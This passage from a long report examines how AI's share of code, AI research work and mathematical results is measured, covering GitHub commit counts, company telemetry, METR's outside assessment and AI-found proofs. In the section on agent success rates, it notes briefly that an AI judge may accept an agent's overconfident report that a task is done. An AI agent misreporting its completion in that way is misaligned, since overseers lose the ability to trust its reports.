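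The 275 million appears to include private commits, because it is almost five times the number of public commits that Kinlan counted a few weeks earlier and is close to the weekly average of about 250 million implied by GitHub's later total of 12.9 billion for the year to September 2025. The 2.6 million covers only public commits, so the 0.9 percent is the number of marked public commits divided by all commits, public and private. If private commits carried Claude Code's mark as often as public ones, the total would have been about 12.4 million marked commits, and the share would again be 4.5 percent.

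Daigle's statement can also mislead about growth. He compared 275 million commits a week with 1 billion in all of 2025, which would mean a 14-fold increase. The 1 billion matches GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), but Conffab describes that report's total of 986 million as pushes, and one push can upload several commits. GitHub now gives a total of 12.9 billion commits for roughly the same year, and 275 million a week is only about a tenth above that rate.

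Willison (2026) reports that GitHub put commits at 7.38 billion a month when it presented its annual report in October, with most of the increase in the second half of 2026. Dividing September's AI commits by April's total would therefore give a share that is far too high, even if both numbers covered the same projects.

Some published shares exclude work by people from the total. Tianzhou (2026), in *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*, found that AI tools opened 9 to 10 percent of pull requests from bot accounts in early 2026. Most of the rest came from programs that do routine jobs such as updating a project's dependencies. The figure is useful for comparing bots, but it doesn't measure AI's share of all pull requests.

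### Whether Claude Code reached 20 percent of commits

*Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos, 5 February 2026) put Claude Code's share of public commits at 4 percent and predicted that it would pass 20 percent of daily commits by the end of the year. Kinlan's figure of 4.5 percent for mid-March suggests slow growth in the weeks between, though the two counts may have used different methods.

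The latest figures are for pull requests. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found Claude Code's mark on 19.4 percent of 1,805 recent public pull requests in late October. In December, Amplifying (2026) reported it on 17.5 percent of all public pull requests created in a single day. This may not be a real decline, since chance alone could shift the October figure by nearly two percentage points and use may vary from day to day.

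Claude Code has therefore come close to 20 percent of public pull requests, but the forecast was about commits. Its share of commits could easily be lower, because many commits never go through a pull request and squashing commits removes the marks that identify Claude Code's work. The share could also be higher if Claude Code makes more commits per pull request than people do.

In Nesbitt's sample of widely used packages, AI tools together accounted for around 5 percent of commits from March to July, with no sign of a rise towards the forecast 20 percent. But *Agentic Much?* found that younger projects were more likely to use agents, so established packages probably understate the share for GitHub as a whole. The forecast looks plausible for new public projects but badly wrong for the older software that many programs depend on. Testing it for GitHub as a whole would require a new count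 of all public commits, using the same method as in March.

### Estimating AI's share of code without marks

Marked commits account for little of the growth in public code. Between the weeks of 29 September 2025 and 16 March 2026, weekly public commits rose by 30 million, while Claude Code's marked commits rose by 2.4 million, or 8 percent of the increase. If unmarked AI work caused all the rest, AI would have been involved in about half the public commits in March. Some of the growth may instead have come from ordinary automated scripts or more people using GitHub, so a better estimate requires examining the code itself.

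Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who is using AI to code?*, published in *Science*. They trained a neural network to tell whether a person or an LLM had written a Python function (a named block of code that does one job). For the AI examples, they had one LLM describe a human-written function in words and a second LLM write a new function from that description. The two versions therefore differed mainly in style, as with the outlines that Liang and colleagues used for papers.

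They tested the network on functions kept out of its training, then ran it on more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 programmers. These are their estimates of AI's share of new Python functions at the end of 2024:

| Country | AI share of Python functions |
|---|---|
| United States | 29% |
| France | 24% |
| Germany | 23% |
| India | 20% |
| Russia | 15% |
| China | 12% |

These figures are out of date, since they come from before most people had used a coding agent. But they show how much a count of marks can miss. Programmers in 2024 mostly used autocomplete and chatbots, and Claude Code did not come out until February 2025, so a search for marks would have found almost nothing in the same code.

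As with text detectors, false positives matter most for the lower estimates. If the false positive rate were a few percentage points higher than assumed, the American estimate would still be above 20 percent after correction, but the Chinese estimate could fall by a third or more. The ranking of countries could also be wrong if the network misclassifies programming habits that are more common in some countries as signs of AI.

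Daniotti and colleagues also compared the number of commits each programmer made over time and estimated that AI had raised it by 3.6 percent. The gain went to experienced programmers, although less experienced ones used AI for more of their code. Comparing programmers with themselves removes fixed differences in skill, but, as in the preprint studies, people may turn to AI when they already have more work to do. Commits are also a poor measure of useful work, particularly if AI changes how people divide up their work.

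### How reliable style is as evidence

A classifier of code has the same problems as a text detector, plus some that come from how programmers work. Many projects use an automatic formatter, which standardizes spacing, line breaks and sometimes quotation marks, and so removes clues about who wrote the code. If the classifier has learned to treat tidy layout as a sign of AI, it could also flag human code once a project adopts a formatter. A law firm's new template could similarly be mistaken for AI drafting in patents.

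Short functions are hard to classify because there are so few ways to write them. A programmer and an LLM may write the same line for a function that returns the larger of two numbers. A classifier could skip short functions, but the estimated AI share would then cover only longer ones. Like text detectors, code classifiers may also be less accurate on output from newer models. Coding agents can also read the surrounding project and copy its style, which may make their code harder to identify.

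Recent work has been more successful at a different task, identifying which agent wrote a pull request. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) used a classifier based on 41 features of the commit messages, the pull request and the code to tell five agents apart in 33,580 pull requests. The classifier had an F1 score of 97.2 percent, a measure that combines the share of each agent's pull requests it found with the share of its attributions that were correct.

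A later study by Ghaleb, which Vaughan (2026) summarises, found that the text around the code was better evidence of the agent's identity than the code itself. This makes unmarked AI code harder to detect, because a programmer who copies an agent's code but writes their own commit message removes the stronger evidence. Even the text may not stay reliable for long. In the first study, the most important clue to Codex was that its commit messages ran over several lines, which OpenAI could change in an update.

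The mix of agents in the data also makes the scores hard to interpret. Codex wrote 64.9 percent of the pull requests in the later study and Claude Code only 1.4 percent, or about 470. The study reports a weighted F1 of 0.96, which counts each agent in proportion to its pull requests. That is well above the 0.51 a classifier would score by labeling every pull request as Codex. But a classifier that missed every Claude Code pull request would score only about 0.014 lower, so the weighted F1 is weak evidence of accuracy on Claude Code. Claude Code now accounts for about three-quarters of the marked pull requests that Amplifying counts each week.

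More importantly, agents wrote all of these pull requests, so the scores don't measure how often the classifier mistakes a person's work for an agent's. Researchers need that false positive rate to estimate AI's share of unmarked code. They could measure it by running the classifier on code from before 2021, both as written and after automatic formatting, and reporting the errors separately for short and long functions. They would then need to measure sensitivity on code from each year's agents, including code that people edited before committing it.

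## Code and research inside companies: telemetry and self-report

Companies can count code that never reaches a public site, and their figures for AI's share of it range from 27 percent to 90 percent or more. OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to measure AI's part in their research, which is harder because the output of most research tasks can't be counted as easily as lines of code.

### How a company computes its share

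A company can count the AI-suggested characters that programmers accept in their editor, count the AI-written lines in merged changes, or ask its developers.

Google's 2024 figure of 50 percent was based on accepted characters. In 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, again put AI's share of new code at 50 percent. It seems unlikely that the share stayed the same while coding agents spread, so the two figures probably count different things. Counting accepted characters works for autocomplete, which offers a few words or lines at a time. But an agent may rewrite twenty files before anyone looks at them, and the company has to decide whether a programmer who keeps the result has "accepted" every character.

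Counting merged lines avoids that question, but the company must still trace each line to whoever wrote it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of merged code was more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. According to a footnote, this is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers the figure conservative because its attribution system has gaps and the remaining lines include code that other software generated.

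Suppose a code change has 1,000 lines. The system correctly attributes 800 to Claude but misses another 60 that Claude wrote. Other software generated 90, and an engineer typed the last 50. The company would report 80 percent, although Claude wrote 86 percent of all the lines and about 95 percent of the lines written by either Claude or a person (860 of 910). The reported share would instead be too high if the system kept crediting Claude with lines that an engineer later rewrote.

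The same footnote is consistent with Redwood Research's earlier suggestion about the "90 percent" claim. The estimate from Anthropic's leaders includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent figure covers only production code.

Surveying developers requires no tracking. DX, a company that studies developer productivity, surveys people at more than 500 organisations every quarter about how much of their merged code they believe AI wrote. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (Reock, 2026) reports an average of 27.4 percent for the first quarter of 2026, up from 22 percent a quarter earlier. Among people who used AI tools every day, the average rose from 24.1 to 30.8 percent.

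| Source | Period | What it measures | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2024 | Accepted characters, out of accepted and typed ones | 50% |
| Alphabet | 2026 | New code at Google | 50% |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Lines merged to production | Over 80% |
| Anthropic's leaders | By mid-2026 | All code, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more |
| Reock | January to March 2026 | Developers' estimates for their own merged code | 27.4% |

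Much of the gap between Anthropic and the DX average is probably real, because Anthropic makes the tool and its staff use its newest models before anyone else. But the DX survey averages developers' percentages without weighting them by how much code each developer merges, so it understates AI's share of the code whenever the people who rely most on AI also merge the most. If one developer merges 1,000 lines of which AI wrote 80 percent, and another merges 200 lines of which AI wrote 20 percent, the average is 50 percent, but AI wrote 840 of the 1,200 lines, or 70 percent.

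The survey's estimate could also be too high. Its published groups are people who use AI tools daily, weekly or monthly, so it may leave out developers who never use them. Nobody knows how well developers remember where their code came from. DX plans to compare their answers with an automatic measure from version control systems, which would give the first good indication of how accurate those answers are.

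### People may be writing as much code as before

A share of 80 percent sounds as if people have stopped writing most of the code they used to write. Anthropic's other figures show that this doesn't follow. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reports, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount that people wrote themselves is:

human-written code = (1 − AI share) × total output

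If an engineer's total output was 1 in 2024 and is 8 now, and Claude writes 80 percent of it, the human-written part is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. People wrote nearly all the code in 2024, so each engineer could now be writing up to 60 percent more code by hand than they did that year. Human-written code falls below its 2024 level only once Claude's share passes 87.5 percent, because 12.5 percent of 8 is 1.

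The 1.6 is an upper limit, because Claude's share is "more than" 80 percent and other software wrote some of the rest. In the invented change above, the engineer typed only 5 percent of the lines. At eight times the output, that share would be 0.4 of the old total. Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing code rather than typing it, and quotes one employee who had written none for about five months. Its engineers probably write less code than they did in 2024, but we can't calculate how much less from the published percentages.

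In late 2025, output per person was about 2.5 times its old level. If Redwood Research was right that Claude wrote about half of the merged lines, the same calculation implies that people were still writing about 1.25 times as much code as before. AI's share would then have risen from almost nothing to half without reducing the amount of code people wrote.

These figures are all per engineer. If Anthropic has twice as many engineers as in 2024 and each writes 20 percent less code by hand, its total human-written code has still risen by 60 percent.

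### What eight times the code is worth

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Redwood Research's objection about low-value code also applies here.

Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much more research an eightfold increase in code implies. Kwa works at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, but the estimate is Kwa's own, and some colleagues dispute it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no human reviewer did.

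The starting point is a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is 0.5 and AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research output.

Kwa shows that this result depends surprisingly little on how easily code can replace other kinds of research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers with plenty of it turn to thinking and writing instead. They might cut their coding time from 50 to 17 percent of the day, and would then have to code about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If code is a good substitute, they might spend 95 percent of the day coding and would need to be only 4.2 times as fast. Research output rises to 2.75 times its old level in the first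 case and 3.07 times in the second.

The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time researchers spent coding. The basic formula gives 1.9 if that share was 30 percent, 2.8 if it was 50 percent, and 4.3 if it was 70 percent. Kwa used 50 percent because it was roughly the median of what people thought reasonable, but says he is very unsure of it.

AI code may also be longer than human code that does the same job. In an early 2025 METR trial, ten developers' completed changes had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI as when they could not. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times. In a version of Kwa's model where AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, that corresponds to 1.8 to 2.1 times the research output.

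Longer code is unlikely to explain most of the increase, though. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing much of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that the newer models' code isn't much wordier.

Some of the extra code does something new but is hardly useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. Researchers may also write more code because coding has become more fun. After allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents multiplied the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5.

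Anthropic calculates average code output per "active contributor", meaning anyone who has added code in the past twelve months. This average can change because the group of contributors changes. It falls if sales staff start making small changes with Claude's help, and it rises if occasional contributors stop, even though nobody is writing more.

### Asking people how much faster they work

In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the extra work that AI makes possible. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR's 2025 trial gives good reason to agree. As Kwa describes it, developers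 in that trial believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

People also give different answers depending on whether the question is about speed or value. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they had in mind METR's earlier findings about overconfidence. If so, better-informed people may give more cautious estimates.

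METR was harsher about an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose. In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

A controlled trial that randomly assigns which tasks people may use AI for could remedy this, but such trials are becoming hard to run. When METR tried to repeat its own, more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, February 2026). Those who refuse are probably the people AI helps most, so a trial without them would understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. And it couldn't reliably measure the time per task for developers who ran several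 agents at once.

An alternative is to study the agents' records. In another piece from February, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An LLM estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and the researcher compared that with the time people spent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent, which is a wide range for seven people. The data cover only tasks for which the staff chose to use Claude Code. The method also counts the full human time for tasks that nobody would have done by hand, which is the low-value work that Redwood Research and Kwa worry about.

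Even a reliable figure for researchers' output wouldn't show how much faster AI research is moving, since research also needs computing power. Kwa cites one rough rule:

research speed = (speed of human work)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If computing power stayed the same, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research. The fourfold gain from the March poll would make research 2.1 times as fast. Yet in April Anthropic put the effect of AI on its progress "well short of" a doubling. It explained that a doubling would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it saw.

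Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that doubling the pace of research would take a much larger speedup, and guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. On that view, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic close to doubling its pace. Either the staff had overestimated their own gains or research was moving faster than Anthropic thought, and the poll couldn't settle which.

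### Sorting research into tasks

Writing code is only part of AI research, and measuring the rest requires a list of what researchers do. The US government's O*NET database lists the tasks in about 1,000 jobs, and economists use it to study automation, but its tasks are too broad for this purpose. One task for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

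Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June, offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. These are deciding what to work on, designing studies and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. Each category has subdivisions. Under "Run", for instance, there is a group of tasks for watching training runs, catching problems as they arise and getting the run back on course. Epoch AI split a task in two if AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. It then rated how far current AI automates each one:

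| Rating | AI's role |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Adds nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasionally handy for looking something up or polishing a write-up |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

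Epoch AI calls its ratings subjective and asks researchers to correct them. It also points out that a list of today's human tasks could be the wrong thing to measure if future AI systems did research differently. For example, they might never need to write a memo summarising their findings if they could share them with each other another way.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. If "leads" means the same as it does on Epoch AI's scale, a person still supervises that work and approves the results.

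The 26 percent figure is compatible with Claude writing over 80 percent of merged code, because code is only one kind of work. Claude can write nearly all the code for an experiment that a person chose, designed and closely directed. Similarly, staff in Anthropic's August 2025 survey said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but most could fully delegate only 0 to 20 percent of it. The change from that range to 26 percent doesn't establish a trend, because the questions differ too much.

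AI's share of research tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose a researcher has two tasks that take 20 hours each. AI takes over one of them, and the researcher now spends 2 hours supervising it. AI leads half of the work if the tasks are weighted equally or by their original hours, but only 9 percent if they are weighted by current human time, because supervision takes 2 of the researcher's 22 hours. Weighted by current human time, AI's share could stay low no matter how much of the work it did, because people would spend nearly all their time on the rest.

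OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses Epoch AI's categories to sort the tokens, or small pieces of text, that its researchers' coding agents produced between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. Output then grew in every category, with notable rises in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

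These figures show how agents' output divides between tasks, not how much of each task agents do rather than people. Planning also takes few words. An agent might produce 100,000 tokens writing an experiment and 50 recommending which one to run next, and the recommendation could matter more. The small share for planning is therefore consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set its research priorities, but is weak evidence for it.

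OpenAI has one sign of change that doesn't depend on agents' logs. Researchers are posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. To OpenAI's knowledge, the questions haven't moved to another human-run channel. If researchers now ask agents instead, AI has replaced some human work that counting code would miss.

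### Agent time and human intervention

The most quoted number from OpenAI's report is that, by mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the people's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and that the figure includes agents started by other agents. Each human workday therefore came with 24.8 hours of agent time, spread over many agents running at once.

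An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, so 3.1 out of 4.1 workdays doesn't mean that AI did 76 percent of the work. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, the 3.1 figure would fall to about 1.6, even though AI's contribution hadn't changed. The figure would rise if an agent spent all night on a hopeless approach.

The average also doesn't show how much use varies between people. A group of ten could average 3.1 agent-workdays if nine people each ran one and the tenth ran 22. OpenAI reports that the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In June, the heaviest 1 percent of Codex users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also counts everybody in its research organisation as a researcher, including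 managers and people who build infrastructure, and its records miss some agent use.

Whether the agents succeed is more informative than how long they run. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes of researchers' tasks and estimate how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

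Anthropic also publishes a success rate, which reached 76 percent on the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The two companies' rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counts a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections, while OpenAI's successes include tasks where people intervened. If agents completed 40 of 100 tasks alone and another 45 with help, the success rate would be 85 percent by OpenAI's definition and 40 percent by Anthropic's.

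Both companies use an AI system as the judge. It may accept an agent's confident report that a job is done, and it can't count an error nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI also leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which makes its success rates too high if agents fail more often on those tasks. Fewer interventions wouldn't necessarily mean that agents had improved, because people also intervene less when they stop watching the agents.

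Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. Its staff found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher took an unproductive detour. They showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then chose between Claude's step and the researcher's. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's step 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time.

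That comparison favours Claude, because it includes only moments when the person chose badly. Anthropic says so, and ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's choice was strong, where the models won only about 20 percent of the time. If the researcher chose badly in one decision out of ten, a model that won 64 percent of those decisions and 20 percent of the rest would beat the researcher on about 24 percent of all decisions. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is better evidence, since every model was tested on the same 129 moments.

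### METR's study inside Anthropic

All the figures so far for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the companies themselves. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data.

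METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving instead of counting lines of code. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' benchmark results on a single scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

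METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that share implies that AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. With the same share, METR's lower and upper figures would give about 1.2 and 2.6 times. The effect compared with having no AI at all should be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's researchers already used some AI in the earlier period.

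The 80 percent figure is the weakest part of the estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. Benchmark scores can show that progress sped up, but explaining why requires judgement based on interviews and internal records.

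The benchmark result also depends on how METR analyses it, and reasonable alternatives give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR sees two possible reasons. The scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low.

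AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers and are easy to score. Progress on messier work could be slower.

Still, METR's result roughly agrees with an estimate that uses different data. Applying the rule for research speed to Kwa's central figure of 2.5 times the output per researcher gives about 1.7. The agreement is some evidence for the two estimates, but not much, since both have wide margins and come from people at METR.

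### What outsiders can check

METR could publish its conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR states at the top of its report that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and which conclusions depended on the redacted material. Lorica points out that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

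Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company said it was "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but most readers would have imagined a lower figure.

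Kwa describes a doubling as a threshold in Anthropic's own assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company in that position has a reason to report a low figure for research speed, but a high one for code when it advertises a coding tool. Readers therefore can't assume that a company's errors all run in the same direction. These incentives don't prove that Anthropic skewed its numbers, and in both cases it published caveats against its own interest.

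Outsiders can test released models on public benchmarks and compare the trend with METR's. They can also check whether a company's figures are consistent with each other, such as the fourfold gain in output and the progress "well short of" a doubling. They can't check how many lines of code Claude wrote, how Anthropic arrived at 26 percent, or whether OpenAI's classifier judged tasks correctly.

Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like these, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could check the share of code written by AI without revealing research secrets. For example, they could draw 300 merged changes at random, ask the engineers within a few days which parts they had typed themselves, and compare the answers with the company's attribution system. OpenAI argues that the law should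 require companies to track and publish their progress towards AI that improves itself.

Companies could also publish amounts alongside percentages. If Anthropic reported how many merged lines per engineer came from Claude, from people typing and from other software, anyone could see whether its engineers write more or less code than they did in 2024.

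## Mathematical results: recording who found the proof

A company can know that AI wrote 80 percent of its code without knowing who had the ideas. The origin of ideas is easier to study in mathematics, where each theorem is a separate finding and other people can check the proof. But you can't tell from a paper's wording who found the proof, and an acknowledgement of AI use may refer to help with the proof or only with the grammar. To estimate AI's share of findings, someone has to record who did what for each result.

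### The record of Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open questions, some famous and many obscure. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website where people can comment on each one. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, started a companion page on GitHub that lists AI's contributions. The page separates full solutions from partial results. It also lists arguments that AI produced on its own separately from joint work with people and from solutions that AI found in old papers.

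The count depends heavily on these distinctions. By early 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since the previous October, mostly by searching the literature. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had asked ChatGPT about one problem, and it pointed him to a published answer. He and Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more. Perhaps a handful of the 100 were original proofs that an LLM had produced with little human input, and Scientific American knew of at least two. Both numbers must be higher now, because models have improved so much since.

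Even when an AI seems to have solved a problem autonomously, the record should note any human help and any similar earlier results. Tao describes problem 728 as solved "more or less autonomously" by AI, which had received some feedback on its first attempt. The website's users had to reconstruct what Erdős meant to ask. Nobody knew of an earlier proof, though people found similar results with similar proofs. In most previous cases, somebody later found a solution in the literature, which makes the AI's proof a rediscovery and lowers the count of original AI proofs.

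People and AI tools both contributed to the work on Problem 367. According to dwohnitmok's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Wouter van Doorn proposed a disproof, and Tao used Google's Gemini to verify a key identity in it. Boris Alexeev then used an AI tool called Aristotle to translate the argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

Tao's page doesn't list work that people did without AI, so it can't be used to calculate AI's share of solutions. The total would have to include results like van Doorn's progress on a problem about square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1), which he made without relying on AI (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

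### The releases of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the results to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and proved special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced some result on about 9 percent of them and fully solved about 6 percent.

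The 722 papers equal about 9 percent of the 8,203 mathematics papers that arXiv received in September. But OpenAI posted them on GitHub, so anyone using arXiv to measure AI's share of mathematics would miss them.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. People still chose the problems. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can check what people asked for in fewer than 3 percent of cases.

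One of the most important results came from outside the standard procedure. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver of the region where these zeros could lie.

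On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original hypothesis. OpenAI had credited its model, but Alpöge's note says that he discovered the proof working with Claude (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Someone counting results by their named authors would record this one as a human result.

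Reports also differ on how long the work took. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) gives about six weeks. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta article that describes months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. A published log of the sessions would show how long the work took and which ideas came from Alpöge.

### Three ways to count six results

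AI's share of findings depends on whether one counts all results equally, weights them by importance, or counts only those that AI found largely alone. The table applies all three methods to six real results. One is the unit-distance problem, in which Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI staff asked a model whether Erdős's conjectured answer was right, and it found an arrangement with more such pairs than he had thought possible, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

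The weights are invented, with 1 for a minor result, 10 for a major one and 100 for the most famous open problem in mathematics.

| Result | AI's part | Largely AI alone? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sawhney's first Erdős problem | Found a published solution | No | 1 |
| Erdős problem 367 | Checked a step and translated the argument into Lean | No | 1 |
| Van Doorn on square-free numbers | None | No | 1 |
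| Erdős problem 728 | Found the proof, after some feedback | Yes | 1 |
| Unit-distance problem | Found the disproof | Yes | 10 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Found the proof jointly with an expert | No | 100 |

AI had some part in five of the six results, or 83 percent. When results are weighted by importance, those five account for 113 of the total weight of 114, or 99 percent. AI found two of the six largely alone, which is 33 percent by number and 10 percent by weight (11 of 114). The six results were hand-picked, so these percentages don't describe mathematics as a whole.

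The weighted figures depend heavily on the Riemann hypothesis. The share that AI found largely alone would be 32 percent if the hypothesis had a weight of 20 instead of 100, and 1 percent if it had a weight of 1,000.

There is no agreed scale for the importance of a result. Leech and colleagues report that the October release includes 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems made that ranking. Importance also changes over time. The result about zeros above 7/8 was unprecedented in October, but six weeks later it followed from Alpöge's theorem. A useful record would store the facts about each result, such as who chose the problem, what feedback people gave and whether an earlier proof exists, so that readers could weigh them for themselves.

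### What a machine-checked proof settles

For Lean to check a theorem, someone has to write the statement and the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks every step against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, regardless of how long the proof is or who found it.

This matters most for large releases that nobody can read quickly. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of its papers within a day because a sign error invalidated one argument and a construction that two other papers relied on. Lean would have rejected the faulty step. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the October results had a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. The two counts may come from different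 times, since OpenAI planned to keep adding Lean proofs. OpenAI warns in its notes that some of the remaining results "could have issues", as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release.

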